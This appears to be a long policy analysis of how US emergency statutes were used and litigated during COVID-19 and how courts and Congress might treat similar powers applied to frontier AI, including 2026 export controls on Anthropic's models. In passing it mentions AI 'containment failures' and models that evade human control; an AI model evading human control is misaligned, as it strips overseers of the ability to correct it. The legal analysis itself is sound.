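During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal officials used statutes from 1944, 1950 and 1970 on a national scale, sometimes within days. In many cases they paid companies or gave them permission to act. The government bought vaccines in advance, allowed their use before full approval and had its own medical orders filled first. Officials also imposed rules on the public, but courts blocked or ended three of the biggest: a ban on evictions, a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers and a mask rule for travellers.

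| Measure | Legal basis | Decision and start | In court | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority-rated medical orders | Defense Production Act, 1950 | From March 2020; binding once a company received one | No court blocked them | As companies filled them |
| Pfizer's first vaccine contract | The Pentagon's power to fund prototypes | July 2020; first doses shipped in December | No court blocked it | As Pfizer delivered |
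| Emergency authorisation of Pfizer's vaccine | Food and drug law, as amended in 2004 | 11 December 2020; first injections three days later | No court overturned it | August 2025 |
| Eviction moratorium | Public Health Service Act, 1944 | September 2020; at once | Supreme Court ruled against it | 26 August 2021 |
| Travel mask mandate | The same section of the 1944 act | 29 January 2021; three days later | Trial judge struck it down | 18 April 2022 |
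| Workplace vaccine-or-test rule | Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970 | 5 November 2021; at once, but a court suspended it the next day | Supreme Court blocked it on 13 January 2022 | 26 January 2022 |
| Vaccine rule for health workers | Medicare and Medicaid law | 5 November 2021; at once, though judges then blocked it in about half the states | Supreme Court allowed it on 13 January 2022 | August 2023 |

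### Paying and permitting

In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a vaccine that was still in trials. It would owe the money only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the vaccine's use and Pfizer delivered the doses. According to Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, such commitments gave companies a reason to build production capacity before approval.

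The FDA can allow an unapproved product during a declared emergency if the product may work, its benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. Pfizer applied for its COVID-19 vaccine with the results of a trial of about 44,000 people, and the FDA agreed three weeks later. In March 2020, the FDA had allowed hospitals to use two malaria drugs against COVID-19 on weaker evidence, then withdrew permission in June because they were unlikely to help.

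Agencies had also placed 73 priority ratings on medical contracts and orders by September 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Under an expedited procedure, a request to place a rating counted as approved unless the White House's coronavirus task force objected within one hour.

It is harder to show that the ratings sped up supply. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) examined 25 rated contracts worth about $3.3 billion. Companies had delivered most of the roughly 181,000 ventilators by the end of September 2020, but demand had fallen by then and the health department had cut back two of the contracts. Masks were still scarce that month, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had unfilled requests for 2.7 million medical N95 respirators.

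American production of N95s rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million a month by May 2021. Four federally backed projects accounted for a little over 50 million of the increase, or roughly a fifth. The Defense Production Act also provided less of the funding than its reputation suggests. The Pentagon reported 60 projects to expand medical production, worth about $3.1 billion, but only six of them, worth about $200 million, used the Act. Five of the six companies that GAO interviewed about this funding said they expanded faster than they could have without it, though companies that receive federal money have a reason to praise it.

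A priority rating does not increase supply. Early in the pandemic, more than ten companies with rated orders were trying to buy the same scarce fabric for masks and ventilators, and officials had to help them find other suppliers. FEMA also used the Act's less common allocations power to restrict an industry, but only to stop exporters from sending protective equipment abroad.

Nobody has measured the overall effect of the Defense Production Act. The federal purchasing database had no field for priority ratings, and Hudson Institute found no comprehensive assessment of what the Act has done for the defence industry. The ratings probably got the government its goods sooner and the money probably expanded production, but there is no good estimate of what would have happened without them.

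Section 708 of the Act, which gives antitrust protection to competitors who cooperate, took longer to use. FEMA did not have an agreement in place until 17 August 2020, five months after President Trump declared a national emergency.

### The eviction moratorium and a 1944 health law

In March 2020 Congress passed a 120-day ban on evictions from homes with certain kinds of federal support. It did not renew the ban in July. In September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued its own ban, which covered rented homes throughout the country and carried criminal penalties.

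The CDC relied on section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act. The section first lets officials make regulations they judge necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. It then lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected animals or articles, and "other measures". Officials had mostly used the section to quarantine people and ban animals that carry disease, such as small turtles.

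A trial judge ruled against the CDC's eviction ban in May 2021 but let it continue during the appeal. In June the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave it in place. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the ban unlawful but voted with the majority because it had only a few weeks to run. It expired on 31 July, and three days later the CDC imposed a slightly narrower version, which lasted 23 days. President Biden said publicly that most legal scholars expected the new ban to fail in court, but that the litigation would give officials time to hand out rental assistance.

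In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court majority thought the statute's list showed what kind of measure Congress had in mind. Everything on the list acts on the disease directly, whereas an eviction spreads disease between states only if the tenant moves to another state while infected. The majority added that even if the text were ambiguous, Congress would have to grant a power this large in clear words. The ban covered at least 80% of the country and between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction, and it intruded on landlord-tenant law, which belongs mainly to the states. The majority took the nearly $50 billion Congress had provided in rental assistance as a rough measure of the ban's economic effect.

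The majority also asked whether the CDC's reading of the law would let it order free grocery delivery to the sick, or make manufacturers give away computers so that people could work from home. The government identified no limit except that the CDC had to think a measure necessary. Citing the steel seizure case, the majority concluded that agencies may not act unlawfully "even in pursuit of desirable ends".

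Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three dissenters, read the list as adding powers over property, not as limiting the general power before it. One of the section's drafters had described it to Congress in much the same way in 1944. Health officials had restricted evictions during an influenza outbreak in 1920, and everyone agreed that the section allowed quarantine, which arguably restricts people more than an eviction ban does. Breyer also pointed out that in December 2020 Congress had itself extended the CDC's ban by a month, citing section 361.

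That extension is the dissent's best evidence, although it also shows that Congress knew how to authorise a ban and then stopped authorising it. The government's failure to name a limit on its power probably hurt its case more than the statute's list of measures such as fumigation and pest control. An official who uses an old statute against an AI model should expect to be asked what limits the power and have an answer ready.

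### The workplace rule

The vaccine-or-test rule fitted its statute better but still failed. It required employers with 100 or more staff to mandate either vaccination or weekly tests and masks for the unvaccinated. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, can issue an emergency standard without first taking public comment if workers face "grave danger" from harmful agents or new hazards and the standard is necessary to protect them. Even this emergency procedure took eight weeks, from Biden's announcement of the plan on 9 September 2021 to OSHA's publication of the rule on 5 November.

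The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022) reports that one appeals court suspended the rule, which would have affected about 84 million workers, after a day and another reinstated it on 17 December. Four weeks later the Supreme Court blocked it again, by six votes to three, because it thought the challengers would probably win. The majority reasoned that the 1970 act covers workplace hazards, whereas people catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sports events. It said that if OSHA could regulate a danger merely because people with jobs also face it, the agency could regulate the "hazards of daily life".

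OSHA's record did not help its case. Before the pandemic it had issued nine emergency standards. Opponents challenged six in court, and only one of those survived in full, according to Reason's *In the Case That Blocked OSHA's Vaccine Mandate, the Justices Disagreed*. The majority accepted that OSHA could make narrower rules, such as rules for laboratories that handle the virus or for especially crowded workplaces.

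The dissenters answered that the virus was plainly a new hazard and a harmful agent, and that the act does not require a danger to exist only at work. Their reading fits the act's words better, but the majority was really asking whether the danger was specific to the workplace, which is what Congress had told OSHA to regulate. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic could face a similar objection. A jailbreak that helps someone break into a bank is just as dangerous when the user is American, so it is an awkward reason for an export control. The risk that foreign spies will obtain a model is a much better reason.

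OSHA withdrew its emergency vaccination and testing rule on 26 January 2022 but kept it as an ordinary proposal, which is not legally binding (*COVID-19 Vaccination and Testing; Emergency Temporary Standard*, 2022).

### Commands that survived

On the day it blocked the workplace rule, the Supreme Court allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money. According to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report Biden v. Missouri*, the health secretary may set conditions on that money to protect patients, and the majority thought the rule "fits neatly" within that power. In Justia's *Corbett v. Transportation Security Administration* (2021), an appeals court upheld the agency's mask directives as part of its duty to keep transport safe and secure, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place.

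Courts therefore accepted some commands. The agencies that won could say they were protecting the patients or passengers Congress had put in their care. But Biden based a vaccine mandate for federal contractors' staff on the 1949 purchasing law that could also support AI safety terms. Courts blocked the mandate in much of the country, though one appeals court sided with him, and he revoked it in May 2023. Security requirements for a model the government is buying are much closer to that law's purpose than vaccination requirements for contractors' employees.

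### Rulings that settled nothing

The litigation over the CDC's mask mandate shows that a court case may settle little. On 18 April 2022, a federal judge in Florida held that "sanitation" in section 361 means cleaning things, not wearing a mask. She also found that the CDC had given only one conclusory sentence to justify skipping public comment. Eleven days later, another judge in the same district interpreted the same section the opposite way and thought the emergency was an obvious reason to act quickly, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *CDC Travel Mask Mandate Litigation* (2022).

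The earlier ruling mattered more because it cancelled the mandate nationwide. The TSA stopped enforcing the mandate the same day, according to *U.S. stops enforcing mask rules on planes after judge's ruling* (Larson, Rutherford and Schlangenstein, 2022). The government appealed, partly to protect the CDC's authority in future emergencies, but the public health emergency ended in May 2023, before the appeals court had ruled. Writing for that court in *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. President of the United States*, Wilson (2023) explained that no mandate remained to uphold or set aside, so the judges dismissed the case and vacated the Florida ruling. The Supreme Court later did the same to a ruling against a vaccine mandate for federal employees, according to SCOTUSblog's *Biden v. Feds for Medical Freedom*.

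An emergency order can thus achieve its purpose before a court decides whether it was legal. The controls on Anthropic's models also ended without a ruling. Officials cannot rely on having that much time, though, since a court suspended the workplace rule after one day.

### How legislatures reacted

By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened officials' public health powers, by Kaiser Health News's count. Ohio's legislature overrode the governor's veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders. Pennsylvania's voters limited the governor's emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Michigan's governor had issued pandemic orders under a 1945 law. The state's supreme court held that law unconstitutional in October 2020, and the legislature repealed it the following July.

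These laws will still apply in a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19. They don't prove that the orders alone caused the backlash, since Republican legislators drove most of it and many of them already distrusted such powers. But the laws mainly limited officials' power to give orders rather than their power to buy supplies.

Congress was more generous with purchasing, providing $10 billion in 2021 for medical supplies under the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service reports that the 2026 House bill to renew the Act would put more emphasis on public health in the Act's definition of national defence. The bill would also limit priority orders, so after an AI incident an official could usually place one only if the president had first declared a national emergency.

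The Supreme Court also relied on the eviction and workplace cases in June 2022, when a majority first used the name "major questions doctrine".

### Would an AI emergency be like a pandemic?

It is tempting to argue that if officials could act on a new virus under decades-old statutes, they could do the same with a dangerous AI model. That depends on how far an AI emergency would share four conditions that helped them in 2020:

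- People could see the harm.
- Congress had already passed laws for that kind of emergency.
- The agencies in charge knew the subject.
- Officials had an accepted way to measure how bad things were.

**Visible harm.** COVID-19 had killed about 750,000 Americans when OSHA published its workplace rule, and AI has done nothing on that scale. The containment failures of summer 2026 were public and serious, but the damage was to computer systems, and Commerce's letter to Anthropic concerned an attack that nobody was known to have carried out. Officials who act before the harm occurs have to persuade a judge with evidence such as test results. The judge who upheld the mask mandate could take the urgency as given, but a judge reviewing a rule against a predicted cyberattack would probably want much more than a one-sentence conclusion, and the letter gave no supporting facts. Visible harm would not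 be enough by itself either, since courts blocked the eviction ban and the workplace rule despite it.

When COVID-19 arrived, federal law already had separate provisions for declaring a health emergency, quarantining people and authorising unapproved medicines. It has nothing similar for AI, so officials would often have to apply an old statute to a new use, roughly as the CDC did with evictions. The FDA's emergency power is also a poor template for AI, because it lifts an existing ban. Nobody may sell an unapproved vaccine, so the FDA can act quickly by permitting one, and it can attach conditions. A developer needs no federal permission to release a model in the United States, so officials have no ban to lift. The closest equivalent was Commerce's partial permission for Mythos 5, which only relaxed a ban that Commerce itself had imposed.

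Federal agencies had only some of the experience they needed in 2020. The CDC and FDA had decades of experience with disease and medicines, but the health department had little experience with the Defense Production Act. FEMA's office for the Act had four full-time employees and borrowed 26 more people, many of whom needed training. For AI the gap is almost the reverse, because the Commerce Department has long experience with export controls and industry surveys but only a small centre for testing models. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about hacking and could lend staff, as the Pentagon lent contracting staff to the health department. No agency is an obvious source of staff for other dangers, such as models that evade human control. Agencies can fix this by hiring and training people before an emergency, which requires money but no new power to command anyone.

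Officials could measure the severity of COVID-19 by counting cases and deaths, even though people disagreed bitterly about how to respond. The CDC's last eviction order applied only in counties with substantial or high transmission and would have ended automatically in any county that fell below that level. Fewer than 20% of counties would have met that test in late June 2021, and over 90% did two months later. AI has no comparable measure of harm. Training compute measures what goes into a model, and the government's hacking benchmark measures what a model can do. Without a public measure of harm, officials struggle to show that an order is no wider than the danger, and nobody can tell when it ought to end. Commerce, for example, never explained what had to change before it would lift the controls on Fable.

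AI is easier to regulate in one respect, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas pandemic orders applied to millions of tenants, workers and travellers. An order to those companies is easier to enforce and looks less like a rule for daily life. It may still have wide effects, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

Companies' own interests are a bigger obstacle. Mask and vaccine makers were mostly happy to make more of a product they already sold at government expense. Officials could get similar cooperation on AI if they paid for testing, better security for model weights or repairs to vulnerable software. An order to withhold a finished model is more like the eviction ban, because it makes a private owner bear the cost of protecting everyone else.

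## How courts limit old powers applied to new technology

An AI developer that objects to a government order can ask a federal judge to set it aside. The judge will usually spend more time on whether the statute authorizes the order than on how dangerous the model is.

### What a judge can examine

For 40 years, under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright*, a case brought by fishing companies that objected to paying for the observers they had to carry. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Under that rule, an agency's view that an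 old statute covers AI counts only as far as it persuades the judge.

The major questions doctrine is harder on the government because it requires more than a plausible reading of the statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the environmental agency had based emission limits for power plants on a shift from coal to cleaner energy. It expected coal's share of American electricity to fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency six to three. Justia's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) gives the Court's reasons: the agency had found an "unheralded power" in a rarely used provision, the stakes were huge, running the electricity grid was outside its expertise, and Congress had repeatedly rejected a similar programme. In such cases the agency must show "clear congressional authorization". An order licensing frontier models under a Cold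 War statute would share at least the first two features.

A judge can also rule that an agency's decision was arbitrary because the agency ignored important evidence or obvious alternatives, or failed to explain its reasoning. The Commerce Department lost in court over TikTok in 2020 partly on this ground. The test doesn't apply to the president's own decisions, but he usually needs an agency to carry them out.

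Constitutional rights limit even an order that a statute plainly allows. The most relevant ones protect speech, fair procedure and private property.

Judges give officials considerable leeway on national security, mainly about facts and predictions. A judge is unlikely to second-guess the National Security Agency on whether a model can break into a power grid. But whether Congress gave anyone the power to stop that model is a legal question, and the steel companies won on a similar question during the Korean War.

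### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and the government argued that a tariff is one way of regulating. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

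The six justices in the majority agreed that IEEPA's text does not authorize tariffs. When Congress delegates power over tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and either limits their size or duration or requires an investigation first. IEEPA does none of this. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that the key provision combines nine verbs with eleven kinds of transaction, which makes 99 possible powers. Only one of them would raise money on the government's reading, and no president had found that power in the statute in nearly 50 years.

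The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes how the justices split into three camps over the major questions doctrine.

| Justices | Does the doctrine apply? | Are the tariffs lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Yes, even to an emergency statute that affects foreign affairs | No |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | There is no need for it, since ordinary reading gives the answer | No |
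| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | No, because this is a foreign affairs case, and the statute is clear enough anyway | Yes |

Chief Justice John Roberts gave a narrow answer on foreign affairs. Only Congress can constitutionally impose tariffs in peacetime, so he saw no reason to presume that it had given that power away in vague words. He left open how the doctrine applies to powers that the president partly shares. Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied that six justices would apparently not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, because Kagan's group rejects it and his own group would make an exception.

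His arithmetic is right, but it helps a president less than it seems to. Kagan reached her result by asking how Congress normally delegates such a power and whether earlier presidents had claimed it, and Roberts asked much the same questions. A court can therefore reject a new use of an old statute without relying on the doctrine.

### What the ruling means for AI

A president can still use IEEPA to forbid Americans to deal with a Chinese AI developer. The majority described blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as ordinary uses of the statute. It declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

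Using old powers to charge money is now much riskier. Mondaq's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* describes powers that raise revenue as especially vulnerable, even if officials call them regulation. A fee on foreign customers of American models would be an obvious target for legal challenges. So would the government's share of Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales in China, although it depends on export licences rather than IEEPA.

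A president might also try to stretch IEEPA to require licenses for American models with foreign investors or customers. He would be claiming a power over a whole domestic industry that no one had found in the law since it was enacted in 1977, and the tariff case suggests he would lose.

Orders under the Defense Production Act raise a different problem, because they mostly concern American companies at home. The six justices in the *West Virginia* majority are still on the Court, and all have applied the major questions doctrine to domestic policy. An emergency would not exempt the statute from that doctrine. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the same six justices rejected the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans under an emergency law.

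The government's best reply would be that the Defense Production Act is about national defence. In his dissent, Kavanaugh repeated his earlier view that the doctrine has no place in "national security or foreign policy contexts". If he, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito put the Act in that category, only three justices would be left to apply the doctrine. But his main examples were a settlement with Iran and the detention of an American who had fought for the Taliban. He also relied on a footnote in which Justice Robert Jackson treated "internal and external affairs" as separate categories. Jackson wrote that footnote in the steel seizure case, where he voted against the president even though the American mills were making steel for weapons in a foreign war.

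Industry surveys and ordinary priority orders should be safe under any of these approaches, because agencies have used them for decades. The further an order moves from that practice, the harder it is to predict how a court will rule. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, expects the decision to affect delegated powers well beyond trade but considers the doctrine's future far from settled.

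### Why some orders never reach a ruling

Congress has exempted nearly everything the Commerce Department does under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on public comment and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A company can still claim that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers (acted *ultra vires*).

An *ultra vires* claim is very hard to win. In July 2020 Commerce put Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The company denied the allegation, argued that ECRA did not allow the listing, and sought a preliminary injunction. A lower court refused, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed that refusal (Justia, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, 2022). To win under the D.C. Circuit's test, a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers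 and broke a clear, mandatory prohibition in the statute. *Out of Control*, an article on the expansion of US export rules, calls domestic challenges to them "relative long shots".

The exemption also removes much of *Loper Bright*'s effect on export controls, because that decision interpreted the APA. If Legion LegalTech had continued its suit over Anthropic's models, it might have lost even after convincing the judge that answering a prompt is probably not an export, because a debatable misreading of "export" is not a plain violation. Moloney (2025) worries that the wider rollback of agency power threatens Commerce's reliance on broad terms such as "national security", but the exemption makes that danger less pressing for export controls.

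In March 2025 the State Department tried to extend the protection by declaring all agency efforts to control international trade a "foreign affairs function", a category that the APA exempts from public comment. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) said the courts would ultimately decide whether that label applies.

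**Secrecy.** An "is informed" letter goes privately to one company, so others harmed by it may not know what it contains. According to Harvard Law Review, the text of the June 2026 letter became public only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Judges can also receive classified evidence that the challenger never sees. Congress has sometimes required more openness. According to the D.C. Circuit (2026), Congress told the Pentagon in 2024 to justify each entry in the unclassified part of its list of Chinese military companies, and set a special rule for court cases involving classified information.

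**Standing.** A person who sues must show that the order caused their injury and that a court can remedy it. Legion pointed to its contractual right to use Fable, MLex reports. The government could have argued that the letter restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans too. That argument would have been weak, because Anthropic had no quick way to separate the two groups and the letter also covered Legion's Canadian developers. Someone who only hoped to use a model that the government had delayed would find it much harder to show standing.

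The company that receives an order has the clearest standing to challenge it but is often the least willing to sue. Anthropic stayed out of Legion's case and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. Anthropic would have to deal with the same officials over its next model.

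**Withdrawal.** Officials can also end a case by withdrawing the order being challenged. In 2007, while one company's appeal was pending, the State Department dropped its policy of refusing that company's applications for arms export licences. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot and vacated the lower court's judgment, so the case left no precedent.

This tactic does not always work. In *West Virginia*, the government said it would not enforce the old power plant rule, but the Court decided the case anyway because the government had not ruled out similar limits in future. A case becomes moot only if it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur. Commerce never ruled out sending Anthropic another letter, so Legion had a reasonable argument for continuing its case. But Legion had its model back and, as a small company, had little reason to pay for more litigation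 just to set a precedent.

### Do measures against foreigners survive more often?

Courts are often said to defer to the government on foreign threats and to review domestic regulation more strictly. The table groups the main rulings by legal ground. "Lost" and "won" refer to the government's result. Some rulings were preliminary.

| Ground | Aimed at foreign companies or trade | Aimed at domestic conduct |
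|---|---|---|
| Reach of the statute | Lost: TikTok (September 2020), *Marland* (2020), tariffs (2026). Won: Changji Esquel (2022) | Lost: steel mills (1952), evictions (2021), workplace vaccine rule (2022), power plants (2022), Anthropic in California (2026). Won: airline masks (2021), health workers' vaccines (2022), Anthropic in Washington (2026). Split: two Florida rulings on travel masks (2022) |
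| Free speech | Lost: WeChat (2020). Won: the TikTok statute (2025) | Lost: Anthropic in California. Won: Anthropic in Washington |
| Notice and a chance to reply | Lost: Hesai (2026) | Lost: Anthropic in California. Won: Anthropic in Washington |
| Reasons and alternatives | Lost: TikTok (December 2020) | Lost: the first Florida mask ruling |

Counting each ruling once, the government won two of eight rulings against foreign targets and four of ten against domestic ones. It was expected to do better against foreign targets, not worse, but there are far too few rulings to show that foreign targets do better in court.

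These rulings are also a biased sample, because many measures against foreigners never produce one. No court has blocked the Kaspersky ban, the connected-vehicle rule, or the restrictions Commerce has placed on chip exports to China since 2022. Measures against foreigners probably survive more often, but mainly because few people can or will challenge them, and ECRA protects many of them from normal review.

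The exceptions to this pattern are fairly easy to explain. The orders against TikTok and WeChat named Chinese companies but stopped Americans from talking to each other, and American importers paid the tariffs. Hesai was a foreign company, but it won on procedure. The domestic rules for health workers and air passengers survived because judges thought the rules did the job Congress had given the agency. The Washington ruling against Anthropic concerned what the government buys, where officials have long had more freedom.

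For AI, whether the burden falls on Americans and whether Congress gave the agency roughly this task are therefore more useful questions than the target's nationality, which is a poor guide. Commerce's June letter was weak on the first question because it took a product away from everyone in the United States.

### A six-month halt on large training runs

Suppose the president orders every company in the United States to pause for six months the training of any model that uses more than 10^27 operations, ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order on AI. He cites the allocations power in the Defense Production Act, because IEEPA requires a foreign interest and domestic training is not an export.

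The Institute for Law & AI described even an order to prioritise other work over dangerous models as unprecedentedly aggressive. An order that only halted training would go further, because it would not assign the chips to anyone or replace the training with defence work. A judge interpreting the Act independently would probably conclude that leaving a data centre idle does not count as allocating it.

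The major questions doctrine further weakens the president's legal case. Developers have built their businesses around large training runs, and a national halt would also affect investors, chipmakers and electricity companies. No president has used the Act to stop an industry from developing a technology because it might be dangerous. The six-month limit helps the president's case a little, but the Supreme Court ended the last eviction ban even though it was meant to run for only two months.

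The Act does not appear to contain a broad exemption from judicial review like ECRA's, so Commerce would have to defend in court its reasons for the rules that put the halt into effect. It would need to explain why 10^27 operations is the right level when a more efficient developer could train an equally dangerous model with fewer. It would also need to explain what the government intended to achieve in six months and why testing before release would not be enough. Courts would give great weight to a finding by intelligence agencies that the next generation of models could disable hospitals, but that finding would not give Commerce authority that the statute lacks.

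Claims based on constitutional rights look weaker. A compute limit applies regardless of the content a model is meant to produce, so even a judge who considered training a form of expression would probably apply a more lenient test than for censorship. The government does not normally have to give each company an individual hearing when it makes a rule for the whole industry. As for property, the Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that a 32-month ban on building near a lake did not automatically require compensation.

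A court would probably strike down the order, and the main uncertainty is who would sue. If the largest developers wanted a pause but feared stopping alone, they might welcome the order. A smaller rival, or a chipmaker that lost sales, could still sue by showing a direct financial injury. A court could suspend the halt within days, as one did with the workplace vaccine rule. Developers regularly save their progress during training, so a two-week halt would delay them by about two weeks.

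## How Congress checks, renews and replaces these powers

Courts can set aside an order that goes beyond a statute, but changing the statute requires an act of Congress, which the president may veto. Congress's control therefore depends largely on what happens when it does nothing. An emergency power under the National Emergencies Act usually continues if Congress does not act, whereas a sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless Congress renews it.

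### The National Emergencies Act

Congress passed the Act in 1976, after senators found that four old emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. It works like this:

1. The president declares an emergency, publishes the declaration and sends it to Congress. He must name the statutes whose powers he intends to use.
2. The emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. He can renew it as often as he likes.
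3. Every six months, each house is supposed to consider a vote on ending the emergency. Congress largely ignored this duty for more than 40 years.
4. Congress can end the emergency at any time by a joint resolution, which goes to the president for signature like a bill.

The original Act let the two houses end an emergency by themselves, through a concurrent resolution, which the president does not sign. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress switched in 1985 to joint resolutions, which the president can veto. A president will normally veto an attempt to end his own emergency, so Congress usually needs two-thirds of each house to take back a power it granted by simple majority.

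By the end of 2025, only three of these resolutions had reached a president.

| Year | Emergency | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Southern border | 245–182 | 59–41 | Trump vetoed it |
| 2019 | Southern border, second attempt | 236–174 | 54–41 | Trump vetoed it |
| 2023 | COVID-19 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Biden signed it |

After the first veto, 248 House members voted to override, 38 short of two-thirds of those voting. When Biden signed the 2023 resolution, he already planned to end the emergency a month later, so Congress has never used the Act to end an emergency that a president wanted to continue. In 2025 the Senate passed four resolutions against the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs. The House avoided votes that year by adopting rules that stopped days from counting towards the Act's deadlines. The Supreme Court, rather than Congress, ended those tariffs.

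More than 40 emergencies were in force at the start of 2025, including one that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The most relevant to AI are the 2015 emergency over cyberattacks and the 2019 emergency over foreign communications technology.

The main reform proposal is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019. It would end an emergency after 30 days unless both houses approved it, and would require another vote for each yearly renewal. A president would then need a majority to continue an emergency, whereas opponents now need two-thirds to end one. But versions of the bill have generally exempted emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, the sanctions law behind most declarations. The new votes would therefore not apply to the rules on foreign communications technology or to sanctions on a Chinese AI developer.

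The Act also does not cover powers that need no emergency. Commerce could send its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, and Biden could demand reports from developers, without a declared emergency.

### The Defense Production Act's expiry dates

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The 2014 and 2018 renewals lasted five and six years, but the recent ones have lasted weeks or months.

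| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Let the powers lapse, then revived them on 12 November |
| 30 January 2026 | Extended them in December 2025, in the annual defence act |
| 30 September 2026 | Extended them on 2 September, in a stopgap funding law |
| 11 December 2026 | Had not agreed a funding deal by 7 December |

Bill Sponsor's *House Bill 5371* gives the date of the law that ended the lapse. The latest extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), is a single sentence that replaces one date with another. Trump signed it on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). On 7 December, Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators had ended the weekend without a deal, and that bills to fund the government and renew military policy were likely that day. Either could carry another extension,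 since Congress used both kinds of bill for the previous ones.

A lapse in the Defense Production Act does less damage than one might expect. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that in autumn 2025 companies still had to fill their existing priority-rated contracts. Agencies could not issue new rated contracts, though they could arguably place new orders under broad contracts that already had a rating. An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the whole Gulf War, and the government used other military purchasing statutes to get its orders filled first.

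Four sections of the Act never expire:

| Section | What it does |
|---|---|
| 104 | Bars wage and price controls under the Act unless Congress authorises them |
| 707 | Protects companies from liability for complying with orders under the Act |
| 708 | Allows voluntary agreements among competitors, with an antitrust defence |
| 721 | Provides for the review of foreign investments |

This list does not include Section 705, the information-gathering power that Biden used for AI reports, or the powers to place priority orders, ration supplies and finance production. A developer that received a demand for test results during a lapse could reasonably ask what law required it to answer. The clause that preserves existing contracts would be weak support for the demand, because it protects obligations "entered into" before the expiry date, and that wording suggests agreements rather than reporting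 duties. A president who wanted quarterly reports on frontier models would be relying on a power that was due to expire four times in less than 15 months.

The expiry dates give Congress leverage because the president needs its vote to keep the powers, but Congress has barely used that leverage. The September extension was part of a bill to keep the government open, which passed the House 370 to 48 and the Senate 90 to 6, according to APPA, a trade association for public utilities. A member who objected to using the Act on AI could not vote against the extension without also voting against funding the government.

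Congress has extended section 705 three times since Biden used it on AI developers and has never narrowed it, so government lawyers could argue that Congress accepted his reading of the law. Such arguments sometimes persuade courts, but this one would be weak, because a one-line change of date does not suggest that anyone considered the question.

### What the DPA Modernization Act would change

The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 on 15 April 2026 to approve a fuller rewrite, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688). It would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The Congressional Research Service found that no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

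The best-known change would limit Title I, which covers priority orders and rationing, to declared emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Research Service describes this as a limit on every use of Title I, but the wording appears narrower. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026), offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill, places the three conditions in the subsection on controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Under that wording, rationing chips across the country would require a declared emergency, but a priority order to one company, such as the one Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to send Anthropic, probably would not.

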